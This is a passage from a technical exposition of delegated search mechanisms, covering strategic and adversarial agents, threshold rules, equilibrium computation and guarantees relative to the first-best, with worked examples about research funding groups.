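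The agency does slightly better here than the 7.56 it gets when the groups can see each other's results, because C sometimes proposes its ambitious project when the modest one would have been enough. With groups A and B from the first example, private information left the agency 0.75 worse off. Whether a principal should let agents see each other's results therefore depends on the instance.

An agent's strategy is much harder to work out in larger problems. An agent with ten elements, each with three possible results, could find any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and its strategy has to specify a proposal for each one. If the values are continuous, there are infinitely many combinations.

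### The likeness to a first-price auction

The agent's problem resembles a bidder's in a sealed-bid first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder who values the item at v and bids b expects a profit of (v − b) × Pr[b wins]. Bidding v would leave no profit, so the bidder offers less and accepts a lower chance of winning, which economists call bid shading. Hajiaghayi and colleagues see the same behaviour in delegated search, where an agent holds back an outcome the principal would like because its rivals may have found nothing good.

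Auction theory has good methods for simple cases. Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one of them bids half its value. If the other has value v and bids b, where b is at most ½, it wins with probability 2b. Its expected payoff is (v − b) × 2b, which is largest at b = v/2. Bidding half its value is therefore each bidder's best reply to a rival who does the same, so this is an equilibrium. For other distributions, economists usually ask what a bidder would gain from bidding slightly more, or use the envelope theorem, which relates a bidder's equilibrium payoff to its chance of winning.

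These methods rely on describing each bidder by a single number, its value, and on letting it adjust its bid in small steps. A delegated agent has a list of outcomes, each with its own x and y, and can offer only what is on the list. An agent whose only outcomes are worth 6 and 10 to the principal can't offer one worth 8. According to Hajiaghayi and colleagues, the standard technique therefore fails even when all the agents are identical.

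### One rule with two very different equilibria

As with a single agent, a principal who knows nothing about the distributions cannot safely reject any proposal. The only single-proposal mechanism left is the one that accepts the best proposal, whatever it is worth. With private information, this mechanism can have an equilibrium in which every agent proposes the outcome that is worst for the principal.

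Hajiaghayi and colleagues show this with identical agents who each hold m elements. Take two agents, let the values to the principal be uniform between 0 and 1, and let an outcome worth x to the principal be worth

y = 1 / (1 − (1 − x)ᵐ)²

to the agent. If the rival proposes its worst outcome, a proposal worth x wins whenever at least one of the rival's m outcomes is worth less than x, which has probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. Multiplying this by y gives an expected payoff of 1 / (1 − (1 − x)ᵐ), which falls as x rises. Each agent's best reply is therefore to propose its own worst outcome too.

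For k agents, Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the principal's loss relative to the first-best can be at least

(m − 1)/(m + 1) − √(ln k / (2m + 3)).

With 2 agents and 50 elements each, the lower bound on the principal's loss is 0.961 − 0.082, or about 0.88, where the best possible outcome is worth 1. An exact calculation puts the loss higher, at 0.96, because the principal receives 0.03 in this equilibrium and the first-best is 0.99. If the same agents had been able to see each other's outcomes, the principal would have received at least 0.97.

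The theorem concerns the worst equilibrium, but this instance also has one in which the principal gets the entire first-best. If the rival proposes whichever of its outcomes is best for the principal, a proposal worth x to the principal wins with probability xᵐ. The agent's expected payoff is then xᵐ / (1 − (1 − x)ᵐ)², which rises with x whenever m is at least 2. Each agent therefore wants to propose the outcome it has found that is best for the principal. The following figures are for an agent with two elements who has found outcomes worth 0.2 and 0.6 to the principal.

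| What the rival does | Agent's expected payoff from proposing 0.2 | Agent's expected payoff from proposing 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes its worst outcome | 2.78 | 1.19 |
| Proposes its best outcome | 0.31 | 0.51 |

With two elements per agent, the principal averages 0.47 in the bad equilibrium and 0.80 in the good one. With 50 elements, the averages are 0.03 and 0.99. The delegation gap is based only on the good equilibrium, so it would show no problem with this instance.

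There is also a reason to expect the bad equilibrium. An agent's expected payoff in it is always at least 1, whatever the agent has found, while in the good equilibrium it is never more than 1. So if the agents have any way of settling on what to expect from each other, they will propose their worst outcomes.

This result depends heavily on the principal not knowing the distribution. If it knew that the values were uniform, it could refuse anything worth less than 0.95. At least one of the 100 outcomes is worth that much 99.4 per cent of the time, so the principal would get at least 0.94 on average in every equilibrium.

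### When the agents' tastes are unrelated to the principal's

In the bad instance, the agents dislike exactly what the principal likes. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also study the milder case in which x and y are independent and both uniform between 0 and 1. They ask whether every agent might simply propose the outcome that is best for the principal, which would give the principal its first-best. They do not show that this is an equilibrium. They show that it is an approximate one, in which no agent can gain more than

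1 − exp(−k² / (2(k − 1)²))

by deviating. This allowance is 0.86 for two agents and 0.46 for ten, and it approaches 0.39 as the number of agents grows.

The allowance is an absolute amount, measured in the same units as y, although Hajiaghayi and colleagues describe it as a constant portion of an agent's utility. If every agent proposes its best outcome for the principal, each wins with probability 1/k and receives ½ on average when it wins, for an expected payoff of 1/(2k), or 0.05 with ten agents. No deviation could raise this above 1/k, or 0.1, because no other proposal wins more often and no outcome is worth more than 1 to the agent. The allowance is 0.46, more than four times the most an agent could earn. An agent who submitted nothing would also meet the condition, so the theorem gives almost no reason to think that agents would comply.

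A simpler argument gives a much better guarantee. No agent can gain more than 1/(2k) by deviating, because an agent who complies gets 1/(2k) and an agent who deviates gets at most 1/k. The actual gain is smaller. With two agents who each hold many elements, the best possible deviation raises an agent's expected payoff from 0.25 to 3 − e, or about 0.28. An agent has little to gain by proposing an outcome the principal values less, because the principal's best outcome is as likely to suit the agent as any other and has the best chance of winning.

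This makes compliance plausible but does not make it an equilibrium. If a few agents start to shade their proposals, the others' chances of winning change, and they may shade theirs too. Nobody has shown where this process ends. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave the exact equilibria as an open problem. They suggest that agents who find the best reply too hard to compute might follow a recommendation to propose whichever of their outcomes is best for the principal. That suggestion is reasonable if the gain from deviating is as small as 0.03.

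### How hard the computation can be

Delegation is a leader-follower game. Computer scientists have studied how long it takes to find the leader's best commitment in such games when a table lists every player's payoff for every combination of actions. Efficient algorithms exist for games with one follower. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) shows that with two followers, the time needed depends on which equilibrium the leader plans for.

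If the followers never randomise, and they always play the equilibrium that is best for the leader, the problem is still easy. An algorithm goes through every combination of the followers' actions. For each one, it solves a linear program to find the leader's best commitment among those that make the combination an equilibrium. The leader then takes the best of these commitments.

Planning for the worst equilibrium is harder, because the leader must also make sure that its commitment doesn't allow some other equilibrium that would leave it worse off. Coniglio and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard with two followers. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve it, and with three or more followers, none can even approximate the solution within a factor that grows polynomially with the size of the game. There may also be no best commitment, because the leader can sometimes get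 as close as it likes to a certain utility without reaching it.

Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti (2017) explain in *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers* that planning for the best equilibrium becomes just as hard if the followers may randomise. Their exact methods could solve games with a leader and two followers who had about nine actions each. With more than 40 actions each, they found solutions guaranteed to be within 35 per cent of the optimum. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (2018) reports earlier findings that planning for the best equilibrium is easy when the followers can correlate their actions, and NP-hard when they move one after another.

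These results do not prove that delegated search is hard, because they concern games with arbitrary payoff tables. In delegated search, the losers always get zero and the principal always takes the best acceptable proposal, which is why the equilibrium was easy to find under complete information. However, an algorithm that is efficient relative to the size of the table may be of little use when the table is enormous. If an agent has 20 possible outcomes, the principal can choose from about a million acceptable sets for that agent alone.

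First-price auctions are a closer comparison because the bidders have private information. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021) proves that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when bids are discrete and bidders may hold different beliefs about the same rival. PPAD problems always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. They include finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules* (2023) points out that the 2021 result left open the more usual case in which everyone shares the same beliefs.

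When values are discrete as well, there may be no equilibrium without randomisation, as with groups C and D. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, again when beliefs may differ. An equilibrium with randomisation always exists, but finding it is PPAD-complete.

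Symmetry makes the auction problem much easier. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for approximate equilibria when bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (2026) gives one that works for any distribution and any set of permitted bids. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) gives efficient algorithms for some auctions with correlated values, using older results on symmetric bidders whose values tend to be high together. One might therefore hope that delegated search is also easier with identical agents.

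But the auction results, good or bad, do not carry over directly to delegated search. The natural translation would give the agent one element for each permitted bid b, worth b to the principal and v − b to the agent. The agent's payoff from every element would then depend on the same private value v, but the delegated search model requires the elements to be independent. A proof that delegated search is hard would need a different construction.

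### A rule that makes honesty the best strategy

The principal can avoid much of this work by choosing rules under which agents don't have to predict each other. Bechtel and Dughmi propose a Myerson-type mechanism, named after Roger Myerson's work on revenue-maximising auctions. Each agent reports every outcome it found and its own utility from each. The principal converts each reported x into a virtual value, using a function it announced in advance for each element. The agent with the highest virtual value wins. The principal then accepts the winner's favourite among its outcomes whose virtual values exceed every rival's.

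In the simplest version, the virtual value is x. For groups A and B, this is the list-everything rule, which gave the agency 7.25 on average, more than any single-proposal mechanism could give it with private information.

Bechtel and Dughmi argue that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other report whatever the rivals do. The rivals' reports set a level that the agent has to beat and cannot change. Since the principal verifies whatever it accepts, the agent can profit only from a real outcome that beats this level. An honest agent already receives its favourite among these outcomes.

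The argument works when there are no ties, but the way the mechanism handles ties breaks it. Suppose an agent has one outcome worth 10 to the principal and 1 to itself, and another worth 7 to the principal and 3 to itself. A rival has an outcome worth 7 to the principal, and the tie-breaking order favours the agent. If the agent reports honestly, it is the sole leader, and the mechanism lets it have only an outcome that is strictly better for the principal than the rival's. It therefore gets the outcome worth 10 to the principal and earns 1. If it hides that outcome, the two agents tie at 7, the agent wins the tie, and it earns 3. This is a counterexample to the proof's claim that an agent never gains by reporting too low a value.

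The principal can fix this by using the tie-breaking order throughout. The winner should be able to choose any outcome that would beat the rivals' reports, including one that would win only on the tie-break. The honest agent in the example then gets 3 straight away and has no reason to hide anything. Ties don't matter if values are continuous and virtual values always rise with x. But a virtual value function with a flat stretch can create ties even when the underlying values all differ.

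With this correction and a virtual value equal to x, the mechanism produces the same result as an ordinary grant call among agents who can see each other's outcomes. The winner gets its favourite among the outcomes that beat every rival's best. Honest agents therefore guarantee the principal at least X₂ without any knowledge of the distributions. In the instance with 50 elements per agent, this is 0.97, compared with 0.03 in the bad equilibrium of the grant call. With groups C and D, however, the mechanism gives the agency 7.56, slightly less than the 7.65 from the grant call with private information. Other virtual values might do better, and Bechtel and Dughmi leave open whether some choice of them is always optimal.

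A dominant strategy also does not rule out other equilibria. Suppose group A always claims that its ambitious project succeeded, whether or not it did, and group B always reports a failure. The agency names A the winner because it claimed 10, but funds A's safe project, which A prefers and which beats B's report. The agency never checks the ambitious project, because it verifies only what it is about to fund. B cannot gain by reporting honestly, since its 7 would still lose to the claimed 10. This is an equilibrium, and it gives the agency 6 every time instead of an average of 7.25. Both groups would do at least as well by being honest, so an analyst may consider this equilibrium unlikely. The agency can also eliminate it by verifying both the winner's highest reported outcome and the one it intends to fund, and rejecting everything if either is false.

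## Designing a mechanism against adversarial agents

If the agents are adversarial, the analyst can skip most of this work. Suppose two identical research groups, E and F, each have a modest project and an ambitious one. The modest project has a one-half chance of working and is worth 4 to the agency if it does. The ambitious project has a one-quarter chance of working and is worth 12 if it does. The agency accepts any project worth at least 4. If both of its projects work, an adversarial group proposes the modest one, because that is worse for the agency and still wins if the other group has found nothing. Each group therefore proposes a project worth 4 half the time, one worth 12 an eighth of the time, and nothing otherwise. The agency takes the better proposal and averages 5.31, compared with a first-best of 6.94.

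The calculation depends on only one fact about each rival, which is whether it might have nothing acceptable to offer. It doesn't require the groups' payoffs or predictions of each other's strategies. If every rival might have nothing acceptable, any acceptable outcome has some chance of winning, and the principal receives the highest of the k agents' worst acceptable outcomes. The condition about winning changes an agent's proposal only when some rival is certain to offer something at least as good, and the agent must then offer something better.

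### A threshold for identical agents

Bechtel and Dughmi use this simplification to prove a guarantee for every agent-symmetric instance. Suppose first that no single value has positive probability. Let X* be the value of the best outcome that any agent holds, so the first-best is E[X*]. The principal sets the same threshold t for every element so that each agent has probability p of holding no outcome worth t or more, where p is a parameter whose value is chosen at the end of the proof.

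The principal's utility again has two parts. All k agents fall short of the threshold with probability pᵏ. Otherwise, at least one makes an acceptable proposal and the principal gets at least t, which contributes (1 − pᵏ)t.

The second part is the excess of the best outcome over t. The principal receives all of it if the agent who holds the best outcome has no other acceptable outcome to propose. This happens with probability at least p because, as in the single-agent proof, if the best outcome comes from element e, the agent's other elements all fall short of t with at least that probability, whatever e is worth. Conditioning on e being the best element of all also rules out any other element being worth more than e, which only makes the others more likely to fall short of t.

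Together, the two parts give

E[principal's utility] ≥ (1 − pᵏ)t + p × E[(X* − t)⁺].

The expected excess is at least E[X*] − t, so the right-hand side is at least

p × E[X*] + (1 − pᵏ − p)t.

For each k, the equation p = 1 − pᵏ has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. With this value of p, the last term is zero and the principal gets at least p × E[X*].

| Number of agents, k | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
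|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first-best guaranteed, p | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The equation balances two risks. If the threshold is low, agents often have a mediocre outcome they can offer instead of an excellent one, and if it is high, the principal may receive nothing acceptable. For any p, the argument guarantees the smaller of p and 1 − pᵏ. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the guarantee is largest where the two are equal.

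Extra agents help because they let the principal be stricter. Under this rule, a lone agent fails half the time. With ten agents, each can fail 84 per cent of the time and the principal still receives something 84 per cent of the time.

Rearranging the equation gives the number of agents needed for a given guarantee, k = ln(1 − p) / ln p. The principal needs 22 agents to guarantee 90 per cent of the first-best, 59 for 95 per cent and 459 for 99 per cent.

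For large k, the shortfall 1 − p is roughly ln k / k. If the shortfall is r/k, the equation becomes

(1 − r/k)ᵏ = r/k.

The left-hand side is close to e⁻ʳ, so r must be a little less than ln k. The shortfall, 1 − p, lies between (ln k − ln ln k)/(2k) and (1 + ln k)/k. With 100 agents, these bounds are 0.015 and 0.056, and the actual shortfall is 0.033. The shortfall therefore stays within constant multiples of ln k / k, which is written p = 1 − Θ(ln k / k).

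The logarithm comes from the same two risks. If each agent reaches the threshold with probability (ln k)/k, the chance that nobody does is about 1/k. But an agent with an exceptional outcome then has roughly a (ln k)/k chance of also having a mediocre one to propose instead.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues had already found thresholds that approach the first-best as the number of agents grows, but only for identically distributed elements worth between 0 and 1, where the probability of a value of x or less is at most xᵅ for some positive α. This bound excludes long shots, which are worthless most of the time. Bechtel and Dughmi's guarantee doesn't require the bound, and it allows one agent's elements to have different distributions.

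The threshold in the proof is designed for the worst instance and can be a poor choice in others. In the previous section's example, two agents each hold 50 elements with values uniform between 0 and 1. The proof's threshold t is then about 0.990. Neither agent has an acceptable element 38 per cent of the time, and the principal averages about 0.61, compared with at least 0.94 for the earlier threshold of 0.95. A principal who knows the distributions should therefore compare several thresholds, which is easy because each agent proposes its lowest acceptable outcome.

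### Agents of unequal strength

The proof needs very little symmetry. Suppose the agents differ, and call the one most likely to reach the threshold the strongest. Let s be the probability that the strongest agent falls short, and r the probability that all the others do. Whoever holds the best outcome has nothing else acceptable with probability at least s, and at least one agent reaches the threshold with probability 1 − sr. The principal can raise the threshold until these two numbers are equal. Its guaranteed share is then

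s = 1 / (1 + r).

If the weaker agents together have an even chance of reaching the threshold, r is ½ and the principal is guaranteed two thirds of the first-best. If they never reach it, r is 1 and the guarantee is one half. With identical agents, r is pᵏ⁻¹ and the formula gives the same p as before.

One half is also the most any mechanism can guarantee when a single agent, which Hajiaghayi and colleagues call a "super-agent", may hold everything of value.

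Bechtel and Dughmi leave open whether a weaker form of symmetry would allow a guarantee above one half. The formula partly answers this question by showing that the agents don't have to be identical, as long as the weaker ones together have a real chance of meeting the standard set for the strongest. A funding agency can estimate this chance from how often, in past calls, groups other than the leading one submitted something good enough to fund.

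### When values are lumpy

The proof assumes that some threshold makes an agent fall short with probability exactly p. Such a threshold may not exist if some values, called atoms, have positive probability, as in groups E and F. With two agents, p should be 0.618, but a group has nothing worth 4 or more with probability 0.375 and nothing worth more than 4 with probability 0.75. A threshold of 4 is therefore too lenient for the proof, and any slightly higher threshold is too strict.

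Bechtel and Dughmi's solution starts with a coin flip for each group. With probability φ, the agency refuses projects worth exactly 4 from that group, and otherwise it accepts them. The agency sets φ so that a group has nothing acceptable with the right probability:

0.375 + φ × 0.375 = 0.618, so φ ≈ 0.65.

The earlier argument now works, and the agency gets at least 61.8 per cent of the first-best on average over the coin flips.

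The coins are needed only for the proof. The agency could flip them in advance and announce the results, and each group would then face an ordinary threshold, either "at least 4" or "more than 4". The average over all possible combinations of results is at least 61.8 per cent of the first-best, so at least one combination must reach 61.8 per cent. The agency can set the thresholds from that combination without flipping any coins.

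The proof doesn't identify the right combination of thresholds. With k agents, there are 2ᵏ ways to assign the two thresholds, but if the agents are identical, only the number facing the stricter one matters, so the agency has k + 1 cases to check. With ten agents, this is 11 cases instead of 1,024. With one agent, the two cases are the pair of rules from the single-agent proof.

For groups E and F, there are three cases.

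| Groups that must exceed 4 | Agency's average |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5.31 |
| One | 5.63 |
| Both | 5.25 |

The best rule treats two identical groups differently. The agency accepts modest projects from one group, so that it has something to fall back on, but accepts only ambitious projects from the other, so that this group can't hide an ambitious project behind a modest one. This rule gives the agency 81 per cent of the first-best payoff. A public agency might find it hard to defend, but treating the groups equally would reduce its payoff by 0.31.

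A single-agent method from Abdi and colleagues avoids atoms. It sets the threshold equal to the sum of the elements' expected excesses over it. Such a threshold always exists because the sum falls continuously as the threshold rises. With one agent, the two parts of the principal's utility then carry weights of 1 − p and p on the same amount. These weights add up to 1 for any p, so the analyst doesn't need to control p. With several agents, the weights are 1 − pᵏ and p. Their sum is at least 1, which is enough to guarantee one half, but it depends on p, so the method doesn't guarantee the larger share.

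### Dealing out the elements at random

Sometimes the principal decides who searches where. For instance, a company that hires several contractors to follow up a list of leads can assign the leads at random. Some leads may be worth far more than others, but no contractor is then likely to get all the valuable ones. Bechtel and Dughmi study this as the shuffled model, in which each element goes to one of the k agents with equal probability and the principal doesn't learn who received what.

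The guarantee is the same p. The principal now chooses t so that the entire pool of elements falls short with probability q. Let qₑ be the probability that element e falls short, so that q is the product of all the qₑ. A given agent receives element e and finds it acceptable with probability (1 − qₑ)/k. The chance that the agent has nothing acceptable is therefore the product, over all elements, of

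1 − (1 − qₑ)/k.

By Bernoulli's inequality, each of these factors is at least qₑ^(1/k), so the product is at least q^(1/k). The holder of the best outcome thus has nothing else acceptable with probability at least q^(1/k), and

E[principal's utility] ≥ (1 − q)t + q^(1/k) × E[(X* − t)⁺].

If q = pᵏ, with the same p as before, the two coefficients are 1 − pᵏ and p, which are equal, so the principal again gets at least p × E[X*].

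Shuffling helps a lot in the instance where a principal with a single agent gets only half of the first-best. If the principal deals the sure element and the long shot to ten agents at random and accepts both, the same agent gets both one time in ten. That agent then hides the long shot, and the principal gets 1. Otherwise the principal gets almost 2, the full first-best. The principal's average is about 1.9, or 95 per cent of the first-best.

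The same guarantee holds if the principal gives every agent an equal number of elements. Since different forms of symmetry lead to the same result, Bechtel and Dughmi conjecture that a more general principle explains it.

### How much better another rule could do

Bechtel and Dughmi use a fully symmetric instance to show that no mechanism can guarantee much more. Each of the k agents holds two elements, and each element is worth 1/ε with a small probability ε and 1 otherwise.

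The first-best approaches 2k + 1 as ε shrinks. Each of the 2k elements contributes ε × (1/ε) = 1 through its chance of a high outcome, and the principal almost always has a low outcome to fall back on, which adds another 1.

The principal should obviously accept every high outcome. The only question is which low outcomes to accept.

- If it accepts none, it collects almost all the value of the high outcomes, which approaches 2k, but it has no fallback.
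- If it accepts a low outcome from one element of one agent, it gains a fallback worth about 1. But the agent now hides any high outcome from its other element whenever it can offer the low one instead, which costs the principal about 1.

These two rules give exactly the same expected utility for every ε:

(1/ε)(1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ) = (1/ε)(1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ⁻¹) + (1 − ε)²ᵏ⁻¹.

Accepting low outcomes from both of an agent's elements is worse, because the agent then proposes a high outcome only if both elements yield one. Accepting a low outcome from a second agent doesn't help, because the principal already has a fallback. The best possible share therefore approaches 2k/(2k + 1) = 1 − 1/(2k + 1). The proof covers only single-proposal mechanisms.

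With ten agents, this limit is 95.2 per cent and the guarantee is 83.5 per cent. Bechtel and Dughmi leave open which of the two is closer to the true value, and published work doesn't appear to have settled the question. The 2025 reading list by Hajiaghayi and Shin includes no later bound for several agents.

A different instance, however, brings the limit down almost to the guarantee. The weakness of the two-outcome instance is that one element provides a reliable fallback, so the principal has to sacrifice very little to get one. Suppose instead that each of k research groups has an ordinary project that is worth 1 and works only with probability a. Each group also has a long shot, which very rarely works but is then extremely valuable, and the k long shots together have an expected value of h. If the agency accepts ordinary projects from j of the groups, and long shots from all of them,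 it gets approximately

1 − (1 − a)ʲ + h(1 − ja/k).

The first part, 1 − (1 − a)ʲ, is the chance that at least one of the j groups has a working ordinary project. The second part is the value of the long shots, minus the value of the successful ones that the j groups hide. Each of these groups hides a successful long shot whenever its ordinary project has also worked. The first-best is approximately 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ + h.

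With ten groups, a = 0.35 and h = 2, the agency does best by accepting ordinary projects from four groups. It then gets 2.54 out of a possible 2.99, or 85.1 per cent. Suitable values of a and h give the following limits for other numbers of agents.

| Agents | Guaranteed by the threshold | Limit from ordinary projects and long shots | Limit from the two-outcome instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
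| 5 | 75.5% | 78.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 83.5% | 85.1% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.5% |

This instance also shows why the logarithm in the guarantee is unavoidable for single-proposal mechanisms. To reduce the chance of being left without a fallback to about 1/k, the agency must accept ordinary projects from enough groups that ja is about ln k. Those groups then hide a fraction (ln k)/k of the long shots' value. If the agency accepts ordinary projects from fewer groups, it is left without a fallback too often. Whichever groups it chooses, it loses a share of the first-best proportional to (ln k)/k. Setting different thresholds for different agents can therefore help in particular instances, as it did with groups E and F, but it can't improve the general guarantee by much.

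Full symmetry doesn't help the principal either. Even if each group held many identical elements, each of which might turn out ordinary, exceptional or worthless, the agency would still have to decide which groups may submit ordinary projects, and the calculation would be almost the same.

### Whether lotteries would help

All these mechanisms are deterministic. If a principal chooses among deterministic rules by lottery and announces the result before the agents make their proposals, it does no better than it would by using the best of those rules, as with the coins for groups E and F.

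A lottery held after the proposals can lead a strategic agent to offer something better, as it did with the sure element and the long shot. An adversarial agent still offers the worse outcome, because any chance of winning is enough. Such lotteries are a poor tool against adversarial agents, and an analyst who wants to study their benefits must use the strategic model and estimate the agents' utilities.

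Nobody seems to have established how much these lotteries could add in the worst case with several strategic agents. The latest evidence, from *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026), concerns a single agent who may propose several items at once. The paper allows any constraint under which every subset of a permitted set is also permitted, such as a fixed budget. In one instance with five items, the first-best is 20.22 and the best deterministic rule gives the principal 10. No rule that accepts proposals at random gives the principal more than 10.022, even if the principal knows the agent's utilities and the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour.

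A variant of that instance shows that no such lottery can guarantee more than about 49.2 per cent (30/61) of the first-best, and a computer-assisted proof lowers the limit to 48.1 per cent. The best known deterministic rule guarantees 41.4 per cent, so lotteries could improve on it by at most about 6.7 percentage points. Bechtel and colleagues found no benefit from lotteries in a harder setting, where searching is costly but the single agent doesn't bear the cost. They constructed an instance with n elements in which the principal's share of the first-best is at most a constant times 1/n^(1/4), and the best lottery of the kind they studied does no better there than the best deterministic rule.

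## Carrying a guarantee from one model to the other

The threshold rule in the previous section guarantees the agency about 84 per cent of the first-best from ten identical adversarial groups. Few research groups are adversaries, but Bechtel and Dughmi prove that the guarantee also holds for strategic groups, which pursue their own interests. They also prove a partial converse. In a large class of instances, some strategic groups would behave exactly as adversaries do, so any limit on what the agency can guarantee with adversarial groups also applies to strategic ones.

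### Why the guarantee carries over

Bechtel and Dughmi show that, for any single-proposal mechanism, the principal gets at least as much from strategic agents as from adversarial ones under the same mechanism, whatever the agents have found.

A strategic agent that has any chance of winning proposes an outcome that could win. An adversary with the same outcomes would propose whichever of those that could win is worst for the principal, so the strategic agent's proposal is at least as good for the principal as the adversary's. This is true of every agent that might win, so the best proposal the principal receives from strategic agents is at least as good as the best it would receive from adversaries.

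If the agency accepts any working project from groups C and D, it averages 7.06 against adversaries. This figure is easy to calculate because each group proposes its modest project whenever that project has worked. In the strategic equilibrium, where both groups randomise, the agency gets 7.65.

However, the published proof skips a step. Whether a proposal can win depends on what the rivals propose, and strategic rivals may not propose what adversaries would. Suppose group G always has two projects, worth 3 and 6 to the agency, and group H has a project worth 5 half the time and nothing otherwise. An adversarial G proposes the 3, which wins when H has nothing but can lose to H's 5. A strategic G that much prefers the 6 always proposes it, so H's 5 can't win. This difference doesn't weaken the guarantee, because better proposals from G only make it harder for H to win with a poor one. The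 guarantee would be at risk if strategic rivals proposed something even worse than adversaries would, and that allowed a poor proposal to win.

If there are finitely many outcomes and no ties, a short induction rules this out. Suppose strategic agents sometimes win with proposals that could never win against adversaries. Take the one of these proposals that is worst for the principal, and let i be the agent who makes it.

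- When i wins, some rival j is proposing something worse than i's proposal, although an adversary in j's place would have proposed something better than i's.
- Agent j could therefore have won by making the adversary's proposal. It must expect a positive payoff, so its actual proposal must have some chance of winning.
- An adversary in j's place passed over that proposal, which it would do only if the proposal could not win against adversaries.

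So j's proposal can also win only against strategic agents, and it is worse than i's, which contradicts the choice of i's as the worst such proposal. If every rival might have nothing acceptable, as under most threshold rules, then any acceptable outcome can win and the induction is unnecessary.

Bechtel and Dughmi state the result for one equilibrium, but their argument covers all of them, so the principal gets its 84 per cent even in the equilibrium that is worst for it. The result is consistent with the earlier instance in which two agents each held 50 uniform elements and the bad equilibrium gave the principal only 0.03. Two adversaries would have given it the same amount under that rule, so there was no better guarantee to carry over.

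The guarantee also holds when agents see each other's results. If the principal got less from strategic agents than from adversarial ones, the agent holding the adversaries' winning outcome could win by proposing it. That agent must therefore already be winning with a proposal it likes at least as much. An adversary in its place could have won with that same proposal and would have preferred it, since it is worse for the principal. This contradicts the assumption that adversaries would give the principal more.

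### Utilities that make agents behave like adversaries

Strategic agents often treat the principal better than adversaries would, as groups C and D do. But Bechtel and Dughmi show that the principal can't guarantee itself more against strategic agents than against adversaries, at least in fully symmetric instances with finitely many outcomes. For each of these instances, they construct strategic agents who behave just like adversaries.

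They rank the possible outcomes from the worst for the principal, ω₁, to the best. Let P be the probability that an agent's rivals hold nothing but copies of ω₁. The agent's utility from the outcome ranked i is

y(ωᵢ) = (P/2)ⁱ.

A proposal that can win at all should win whenever the rivals hold only ω₁, so its chance of winning is at least P. Proposing ωᵢ is then worth at least (P/2)ⁱ × P to the agent. Any higher-ranked outcome is worth at most (P/2)ⁱ⁺¹, half as much, even if it is certain to win. The agent therefore proposes the worst outcome that can win.

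Suppose two groups hold two ideas each, and each idea is worth 1 to the agency with probability ½, 5 with probability ¼ and 10 with probability ¼. The probability that a group's rival holds only ideas worth 1 is P = ¼.

| Worth to the agency | Worth to the group | Least the group can expect, if the proposal can win | Most the group can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/64 | 1/256 | 1/64 |
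| 10 | 1/512 | 1/2,048 | 1/512 |

The least a group can expect from a project worth 1 is twice the most it can expect from a project worth 5, and the same is true of projects worth 5 and 10.

Proposing the worst outcome that can win is always a best reply, but which outcome that is may depend on the rivals' behaviour. It is therefore not quite a dominant strategy, as Bechtel and Dughmi call it. For example, suppose the agency accepts everything and one group wins all ties. If the favoured group submits something, the other group can't win with a 1 and has to offer a 5 or a 10 if it has one.

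The proof also has a gap. Under some unusual rules, a proposal that would lose if the rivals held only ω₁ can still win in other cases. Suppose each idea is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, and two groups again hold two ideas each. The agency accepts any project from group G but only projects worth 1 from group H, which wins all ties. G can then win with a 1 only if both of H's ideas are worth 2, which has probability 0.01. P is 0.81, so the construction gives G a utility of 0.405 from a 1 and 0.164 from a 2. G expects 0.004 from proposing a 1 and 0.164 from proposing a 2, so it proposes a 2 whenever it has one, while an adversary with both would propose the 1.

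The lemma is supposed to cover every single-proposal mechanism, even a rule like this one that no sensible agency would use. The analyst can repair the lemma by replacing P with the probability of the rarest combination of outcomes that the rivals could hold, which is 0.01 here. As long as the rivals don't randomise, any proposal that can win does so with at least that probability. The repair is unnecessary for a threshold rule that breaks ties by a fixed order of groups, because a group whose worst outcomes are acceptable always has something acceptable to propose.

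The construction also works without full symmetry if P is chosen in a similar way. Bechtel and Dughmi expected this but did not show it. Groups E and F each have nothing to offer with probability 3/8. If a modest project is worth 3/16 to a group and an ambitious one 9/256, each group proposes the modest one whenever it works and the agency accepts it. The agency then gets 5.31 on average from accepting any working project, the same as with adversaries. The limits in the previous section that came from ordinary projects and long shots apply to strategic agents for the same reason.

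Some of these examples require much more extreme preferences than others. In the example with outcomes worth 1, 5 and 10, a group values each outcome 8 times as much as the one the agency ranks just above it. With ten groups instead of two, the construction requires a factor of 2 × 4⁹ = 524,288, and few research groups would prefer a mediocre project to a good one by that much. For ten groups with ordinary projects and long shots, a factor of 49 is enough to reduce the agency to 85.1 per cent. In Bechtel and Dughmi's two-outcome instance, a group needs only a slight preference for the low outcome, because high outcomes are so rare that a low one the agency needs as a fallback is almost always chosen. But in that instance a principal with ten agents loses less than 5 per cent of the first-best.

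### What the transfer depends on

Both results apply to a single round of proposals under a deterministic rule. They also assume that the principal verifies outcomes, that the agents don't collude, and that no agent would rather lose than win. If one of these assumptions is false, strategic agents can leave the principal worse off than the adversaries in the model would, or a limit proved for adversaries may not apply to strategic agents.

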